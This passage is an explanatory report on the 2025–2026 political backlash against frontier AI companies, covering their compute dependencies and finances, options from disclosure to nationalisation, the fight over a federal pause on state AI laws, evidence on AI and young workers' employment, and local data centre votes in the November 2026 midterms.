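# The political backlash against frontier AI companies and the case for regulating their market power

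## The companies, the market and the terms of the dispute

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step help. The best known are OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google unit behind Gemini. During 2025 and 2026 these companies drew a political backlash, chiefly in the United States. Some people feared for their jobs. Others objected to the data centres being built near their homes, the fortunes the industry was making, or the idea that a few executives could decide who uses the strongest systems. Legislators responded with proposals ranging from requiring the companies to publish safety information to putting half of their stock in public hands.

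### From chips to products

AI models need specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, install the chips in data centres and rent out the processing power, which the industry calls compute. A developer such as Anthropic needs compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters on huge amounts of data, and more compute to run it for customers. Customers use the model through a chatbot, a coding assistant or another firm's software. In the last case, the software sends text to the model and the firm pays by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word.

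The companies along this chain depend on and compete with one another. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic published before listing on the stock market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's compute. They have also invested heavily in Anthropic, buy its models, and sell competing AI. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business to compete better. The prospectus lists deals, signed between May and October 2026, to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres that partners will set up and manage for it.

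Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A newcomer therefore has to spend billions before it has anything to sell, which is one reason people suspect that the number of frontier companies will stay small.

### What the companies are worth and what they earn

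Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion at the time and Apple, the largest company, $5.1 trillion. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offer price.

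OpenAI is still private, and its accounts reach the public through leaks. In the table below, Anthropic's results come from its securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue and margin come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), its operating loss from *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and its valuation from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

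| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin (leaves out stock-based pay, among other costs) | 15% | −109% |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.75 trillion (first day of trading) | $1.25 trillion (sought from private investors) |

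Anthropic's revenue includes all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the true revenue gap is probably smaller than $7 billion. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on the high price of compute bought at short notice, but the quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and without them it would have shown a profit. It made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

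Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relayed reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's plan. The company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its asking valuation, and expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. It still had about $130 billion on its balance sheet. Google has no comparable figures because it builds its models inside a much larger business funded mostly by advertising.

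Judged by their accounts alone, these companies do not look excessively powerful. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, though some of the contracts run for twenty years. Its customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Investors who value the company at $1.75 trillion are betting that large profits will come, and it is fair to ask where those profits would come from if rivals keep cutting prices.

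### Market power, gatekeeping and nationalisation

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen its terms or shut out rivals without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. An AI developer would have it if it could double its price per token and keep its customers because no other model met their needs. In the third quarter of 2026, however, price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth, and OpenAI had also been cutting prices aggressively. A company can still have market power while its prices fall, for example if it shuts out a rival that depends on it for models or compute. Whether this is happening in AI is an open question for competition authorities.

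Gatekeeping means deciding which customers, rivals or countries may use a model, and on what terms. If a developer builds a model that is very good at finding security holes in software, and lets fifty large American companies use it but refuses a hospital in Brazil, the hospital is worse off even though the developer has not raised any price. Brazilian voters also had no say in the decision. The refusal matters little if another company soon sells an equally good model, but it matters a great deal during the months when one company is clearly ahead.

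Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company, or of a controlling share of it. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, when a public board took them over and the private owners received compensation. People now use the word loosely for almost any strong government intervention in AI. A government that forbids a company to sell a model abroad gains control over the company but has not nationalised it, because the shareholders still own the business and take the profits.

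### The ladder of public control

Between leaving the companies alone and owning them there are several steps, here from lightest to heaviest:

1. Disclosure. The company must publish certain information or hand it to the government, such as safety test results or a report after an accident. Every other decision stays with the company.
2. Taxation. The state takes a share of the money. It can tax profits, or it can levy an excise tax, which falls on a product or activity whether or not the seller makes a profit. A charge on each token would be an excise tax.
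3. Competition enforcement. Authorities can block a merger or punish a firm for shutting out rivals. They can also seek structural separation, a rule that a firm may not own businesses in two linked markets, for example a cloud service and a model developer.
4. Utility-style duties. The company must serve all comers on the same published terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. Lawyers call this common carriage. A regulator may also review prices.
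5. Licensing. The company may not release a product until a regulator approves it, which is how new medicines reach the market.
6. A minority stake. The state holds some of the shares, with or without votes and board seats, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel since 2025.
7. Full ownership. The state appoints the management and keeps the profits, and it also bears the losses.

The order is rough because a measure can change who gets the money without changing who makes the decisions, or the reverse. A tax or a block of non-voting shares moves money to the public but leaves the executives in charge. Licensing can stop a product without raising any revenue. A 10% non-voting stake therefore gives a government less say over a dangerous model than a licensing law would, although the stake ranks higher and sounds more drastic.

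Full government ownership would settle who is in charge, but its supporters sometimes overlook that the government of the day would then control access to the technology. A citizen who distrusts the five chief executives may not feel safer with a president in control, and users abroad, such as a hospital in Brazil, have no vote in either case.

### Four complaints in one argument

Much of the public debate treats complaints about the AI companies as a single grievance. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes data centres as a visible focus for Americans' wider worries about AI, above all about work. The debate combines at least four complaints, and a remedy for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

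If AI models can do an accountant's work, the accountant loses out whether one company sells the models or twenty do. Breaking up the industry might even speed up job losses, since competition makes the models cheaper. For people who put jobs first, taxes and help for workers should matter much more than the number of developers. People disagree sharply about how many jobs AI will destroy.

The complaint about wealth concerns who owns the gains. Competition would help somewhat by lowering profits and passing the benefit to customers, and a tax or public shareholding would too. Concentrated wealth would trouble many people even if nobody lost a job, because money buys political influence. Brookings reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that industry figures set up to back AI-friendly candidates, started with $140 million.

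Left and right sound most alike on private control over access. Brookings pairs the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who sees "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent", with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who has long argued that the big technology companies have too much power over the economy and democracy. Going public has not spread that control very widely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to oversee the company. A tax would not change these arrangements.

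Another fear is that someone will use a model to attack a power grid or make a weapon, or that AI systems will slip out of human control. More competition can increase these risks, because more companies would hold dangerous models and each would feel pressure to release them early. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, weaken the gatekeepers, but nobody can recall one after a mistake. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous is also gatekeeping, so one critic may see the decision as responsible and another may see it as arrogant.

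Some critics of the industry think the risk of catastrophe has received too much attention. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stronger checks on corporate power over AI, argued in 2025 that talk of existential risk had distracted policymakers from existing harms, such as discriminatory systems. It also argued that this talk had brought governments closer to the companies, because most safety work was voluntary and industry-led. This is partly right. But the institute's own account also includes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk that would have required safety documentation and reviews from the largest developers. Much of the industry fought the bill until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies would be unlikely to have opposed it so strongly if fear of catastrophe simply served their interests.

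### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

In 2023 the companies were asking for regulation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that it was essential. By 2025 the mood in Washington had changed. When President Donald Trump took office that January, he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and argued that regulation could mean losing to China. Congress had passed no general AI law and states had begun passing their own, so the industry's allies targeted the state laws.

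Supporters of a pause on state AI laws tried to pass it as part of the large tax and spending bill that Trump called "big, beautiful". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, added a provision to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and an early version tied the pause to $500 million of new federal broadband money, as Reason reported in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow fifty different sets of state rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones, so the ban would mean no rules at all for a decade.

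The opposition came from Cruz's own party as much as from Democrats. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised a letter against the ban that most Republican governors signed, and parents whose children had died after harm online also lobbied against the ban, PBS reported. Republican senators whose states already had AI laws wanted to keep them, and some worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). Cruz tried to save the provision by cutting its term from ten years to five. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a deal, then withdrew, saying that the text could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She proposed striking the whole provision, together with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

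On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. There was less agreement than the vote suggests. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that Cruz voted to strike the ban he had championed, presumably because he could see that he had lost. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July, and nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force.

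By November the ban was under consideration again, and this time Republicans argued over it in public. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found that Trump and his technology adviser David Sacks sided with the industry, while prominent figures in the president's own movement opposed them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, insisted that states keep the right to regulate AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the policy's unpopularity on Sacks, whom he called a representative of Big Tech. The industry's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, asked whether Americans would rather have China in charge of the technology. A poll for the public relations firm Edelman that month suggested that the public would be hard to persuade, with 32% of Americans confident about AI and 17% wanting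 more of it in everyday life.

After Congress again failed to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states that did not comply, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law firm Moore & Van Allen told its clients that the national standard Trump wanted would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions addressed some of the complaints that Blackburn and the governors had made in July. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. That takes Congress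 or a court, and the state laws were still on the books when 2026 began.

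## Warnings of mass job loss and what the employment figures show

The best-known forecast of mass job loss came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The low end of that range equals the peak of American unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis. Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI would make some categories of work disappear, such as customer support, but he gave no such figure.

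Other business leaders were divided. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worrying that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years even without a recession, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The gloomier forecasts found support in Washington. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the AI companies over job losses in many episodes of his War Room show, and that the White House rebuffed Republican lawmakers' repeated attempts to introduce bills on the subject.

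By mid-2026, Altman and Amodei had both softened their warnings of job loss. Altman said he had expected AI to displace more workers by then than it had. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that both had withdrawn their earlier forecasts while preparing to list their companies on the stock market.

On 5 June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that AI chief executives had begun to walk back their claims about jobs, "but the damage to public trust is done". He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half of the largest AI companies' stock in public hands. Sacks opposed the bill, though he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He understood why it appealed even to conservatives, and he blamed the chief executives for playing up the risks of AI without explaining its benefits.

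There is some truth in this. A warning of 20% unemployment is more alarming from the head of an AI company than from a trade union, and it gave the industry's opponents a line to quote. The forecasts also served as advertising, since an employer who hears that AI will soon replace junior staff may want to buy it. But Sacks had his own reason to blame the executives, because some conservatives had blamed him the previous November for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy. Amodei's forecast has also not yet been refuted, since the five years it covers run to 2030. The employment figures can only show whether the labour market was moving towards his forecast by late 2026.

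### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and had been below 5% since September 2021, according to official figures in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). About ten million more Americans would have to be out of work for the rate to reach even 10%.

Unemployment could stay low even if AI eliminated many jobs in particular professions, as long as the people who lost them found other work. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, therefore tracks the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing accountants and programmers in large numbers, their share should be shrinking unusually fast. The lab's first study, in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found a broadly stable labour market, as the researchers explained in an article for Brookings.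 The mix of occupations was shifting in some industries, but the shift had begun before ChatGPT, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's updated analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

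Researchers with other data have mostly agreed. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers whose jobs AI could most easily do. A Danish study of 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms found no significant effect on pay or hours, but its data cover 2023 and 2024, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now. Digital Applied (2026) describes both studies.

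*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, differs from the other evidence on pay. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most. The lowest earners fared worst, and the highest earners showed no significant effect. Edlich and Slok think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. The decline is hard to reconcile with the payroll records below, in which base pay has barely responded to AI.

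The occupational mix is a blunt measure. If a software firm stops hiring graduates and recruits the same number of experienced programmers instead, the mix stays the same, but graduates lose a route into the profession.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), examines whether this is happening using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Software development and customer service are among the exposed fields.

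Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no economy-wide displacement. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline finding is that employment of young people in the exposed jobs was 19% lower in 2026 than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 workers for every 100 in 2022, instead of 110).

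About half of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere, so young people have not lost 19% of the exposed jobs. The 19% is also not comparable with the 16% in an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in under a year.

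Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses fall mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the task for them. Where they use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Smith (2026) gives the researchers' explanation that AI is good at knowledge that someone has written down, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

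The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some evidence points to AI, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations or allow for remote work. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. It is also larger at ADP's clients, which tend to be big firms with many jobs exposed to AI, than in national surveys.

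Government records show a similar decline, with similar doubts about its cause. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, uses data that match employers to their employees. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, chiefly because firms there hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that rising interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring also dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had put it to work. Employers may have held back in anticipation, but something else that happened around the end of 2022 may also have contributed.

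In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) estimated each subject's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates usually take, then compared how graduates fared before and after late 2022. According to the Census Bureau's edition of the paper, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

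Fairlie and Wu looked for the same damage in the official household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate and did not find it. They focused on June, July and August, when many new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year. If AI had kept the class of 2026 from finding work, the effect should have shown up in those months. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher than in the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

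The disagreement may come partly from what each group counted. A computing graduate who wanted a programming job but works in a shop for lower pay counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not change. The household survey is also far smaller than the payroll files and could miss a modest change in such a narrow group. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that young graduates were less likely to be in jobs that need no degree than they were in 2017. The institute doubts that AI explains their weak job market.

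AI has most likely made it harder for young people to get into occupations exposed to it, though nobody has established by how much. It has not yet put many people of any age out of work.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The job-loss figures in headlines usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total. That brought the year's AI-attributed total to 142,393, up 160% on the same months of 2025. Two thirds of the 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026.

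Total announced job cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 in the first eleven months, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Much of that fall is unrelated to AI, because the 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that *Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Excluding those cuts, the total still fell by roughly a fifth.

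The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 amount to less than one in a thousand of America's roughly 160 million jobs. The monthly totals vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142 cuts in December 2025, 1,265 in October 2026 and almost 21,000 in November. Procter & Gamble, the Ohio consumer goods company, announced plans in November to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director. Ohio's announced cuts rose to 15,790, from 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan probably accounts for much of the increase. Most of those workers will still have had their jobs in December, and some of the cuts may never happen.

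Nobody checks the reasons firms give for layoffs, and a firm can gain by naming AI. Investors take it as bad news if a firm says it hired too many people or lost customers to a rival, but its share price may rise if it says AI lets it do the same work with fewer people. Critics call it AI washing when a firm blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Lichtenberg reported that Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, told other executives in June 2026 that AI washing was feeding the demand for nationalisation, and that a boss who credits AI for layoffs that a competitor really caused might as well "go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also thinks AI has been a scapegoat for downsizing, though he has an interest in that view because he invests in AI companies.

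Some technology companies have also cited their spending on AI when cutting staff. A company that dismisses 5,000 people to pay for data centres has in one sense cut jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing those people's work.

The count also misses job losses. If a company with 100 customer service agents, of whom 30 leave every year, installs a chatbot and stops replacing them, it will have 70 agents after a year without announcing or making any layoffs. The Stanford and Census researchers found this pattern, with fewer hires rather than more departures. Executives may also become reluctant to mention AI as political opposition to it grows, so the count could fall while the number of jobs AI replaces rises.

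### What workers and students expect

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,250 American workers between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Asked whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, for example because their previous tasks were automated, about 3% said yes, 95% said no and the rest were unsure, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, and about 6% had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI. The results surprised Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist.

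Three per cent of American workers would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times the Challenger count. Neither number is very reliable. Workers often do not know why they lost a job, and with a sample this size the true share could easily be 2% or 4%.

Far more people worry about AI taking jobs than say it has hurt them. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 American adults, and more than 70% worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Built In contrasted this result with the Yale findings. The Reuters/Ipsos and Dixon polls are compatible because Dixon asked people about their own past, while Reuters and Ipsos asked about everyone's future.

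Students are already acting on their expectations about AI and jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported that October. These programmes have lost 18% of their undergraduates over two years. According to The College Investor, a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation found that 47% of college students had considered switching subjects because of AI.

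The fall in computing enrolment reflects students' guesses about the job market four years ahead, not job losses. Someone who turned down a computing degree in 2026 would have looked for work in about 2030. In the past, students took a few years to react to changes in the job market because they first had to see how older students fared. Fortune (2026) reported that a Goldman Sachs analyst told clients the current shift may be quicker because AI is so much in the news. If the students' guesses are wrong, employers could be short of programmers, partly because of forecasts that the forecasters have since softened.

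### Acting before the harm is measurable

Fears of job loss far exceed the displacement measured so far, but that does not mean governments should wait for the statistics to catch up. Andreessen says that AI was not good enough until December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, the low displacement measured from 2023 to 2025 is weak evidence about 2027, because employers had little to replace people with. Firms also take time to reorganise their work around AI, and many may put off hard decisions until a recession forces them to act.

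AI may also harm workers in ways that hardly show up in the unemployment rate. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is fairly confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects it to push many people through costly job changes, often with lower pay, over years and probably decades.

A government should require more evidence for policies that would do more harm if the forecast is wrong. Limiting what companies may automate needs a strong case because it would give up cheaper services now to prevent losses that may never come. A measure that takes effect only if job losses occur needs much less evidence. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh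 a bigger safety net*, 2026). If the rate stays near 4%, the longer benefits would cost nothing. If it jumps, Congress would not have to write the rules during a slump, and people out of work would need the money whether AI or an ordinary recession was to blame.

But such a trigger would do little for the young people in the payroll records. Many were never hired for the jobs they would otherwise have had, and those who settled for a worse job are not unemployed. Helping them would take a different trigger, such as a fall in the number of people under 25 hired. The Census Bureau data that Tucker used already include that number for every quarter.

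## Data centre votes and the November 2026 midterm elections

Opposition to the AI companies has focused on data centres, and the main reason is probably that people who fear losing their jobs to AI have a say in where the industry builds but no direct say in whether employers use the technology. A data centre usually needs zoning approval, and often a tax deal, from a city council or county board whose members live nearby and have to win re-election.

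Data centres are also easy to see and to dislike. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worried about water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on the local grid. In return, a town can get investment, new infrastructure, a great deal of property tax and jobs, though most of the jobs end when construction does. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When his team explained that data centres keep services such as Netflix running, some replied that those services already worked fine.

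Higher electricity bills are the complaint about data centres that affects people over the widest area. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, and the utility may have to build new lines and power stations to supply it. Unless the state regulator makes the data centre pay for them, the cost is added to the bills of all the utility's customers, including those who live nowhere near the site. How much a project adds to bills therefore depends on the state's rules.

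AI was a minor issue for some opponents. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the votes to Black environmental organisers' years-long fight over utility costs and pollution.

### Projects stopped and moratoriums proposed

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The group, which sells research on the political risks of data centre projects, saw this as a lasting change. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but that was still more than double the quarterly average for 2025. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*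 (2026) reports that there were 833 opposition groups in 49 states by June, twice as many as at the end of 2025.

In a narrower count of cancelled projects alone, Relae recorded 16 in the third quarter, worth about $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

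The dollar figures probably overstate how much investment the country lost, because they are based on developers' own plans, delayed projects may still go ahead, and a company refused by one county can try another. They are also small compared with the $10 trillion that the industry hopes to spend on building.

Data Center Watch found that state legislators had filed more than 300 data centre bills by mid-February, and that members of both parties had proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. These temporary halts give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first statewide ban. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use. By September, some governments were imposing restrictions before any developer had made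 a proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

### The results of 3 November

Data centres were on the ballot in 41 local contests across ten states, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or declared opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review requirement for industrial projects, including data centres.

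Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others, including Urbana and Piqua, banned them outright. The 25-megawatt limit allows an ordinary company's server building but not an AI campus, which may need hundreds of megawatts. Some of the seven Illinois votes were only advisory. One Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, whether or not it is a data centre.

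The 40 out of 41 result doesn't show how Americans in general would vote, because these questions mostly reached the ballot in places where people were already arguing about data centres. A Bowling Green State University poll taken in October is a better guide to wider opinion, at least in Ohio, where Trapnell reports that 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. But Ohio ranks fifth among the states for data centre projects, so its residents have had more reason than most to form a view.

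Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The Texas result matters most to the industry. Gina Hinojosa beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt data centre construction until the legislature passes a law on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislative session ends in mid-2027.

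Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas will account for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity due in 2028. Most of the data centres expected in 2027 are already under construction, so a short halt would do limited damage, but one of more than six months would cause long delays. Curi says nearly two thirds of 2028 capacity could face delays if Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, where Democrats also won, are included. This is an upper limit, because the winners in Ohio and Georgia favour restrictions but had not specified them, and most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

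### Clarksville's two referendums

In Clarksville, Arkansas, a city of fewer than 10,000 people, the argument was over money for a data centre that the company Serverfarm wants to develop. In July 2026 the city council passed two ordinances to help finance it, one authorising up to $50 billion of industrial development bonds for equipment and improvements and the other up to $5 billion for land (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

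Together the bonds could exceed $5 million per resident, but this would not be ordinary borrowing by the city. In such deals, the city issues the bonds, holds title to the property and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bondholders. Because a city pays no property tax on what it owns, the company avoids that tax and instead makes an agreed payment in lieu of taxes. Both Clarksville ordinances provided for such a payment.

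Opponents gathered 425 signatures against each ordinance, enough to force two referendums, which the city set for 1 December. Each ordinance needed a simple majority to be upheld. Neither vote would directly decide whether Serverfarm may build. If voters rejected the bonds, the company could still finance the project itself and pay the full tax, offer the city better terms, or build elsewhere.

The case for the ordinances is that even a reduced payment on a project this size would bring Clarksville far more than the tax on undeveloped land. But the city would be giving a discount to a company that might have come anyway, in return for a building with few permanent jobs. A council can rarely tell whether the discount is needed, because only the company knows what it would accept. A credible threat of defeat at the polls may therefore get a town a better offer, even if most residents want the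 data centre.

Two other places scheduled more direct votes on data centres for December. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on the 15th on banning those that use 25 megawatts or more, in response to one planned by the developer Stark Power. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on the 8th on a 180-day moratorium. The day after the midterms, its select board lowered the moratorium's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the floor area of a large house.

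### What the AI committees bought

The industry also spent money on these elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

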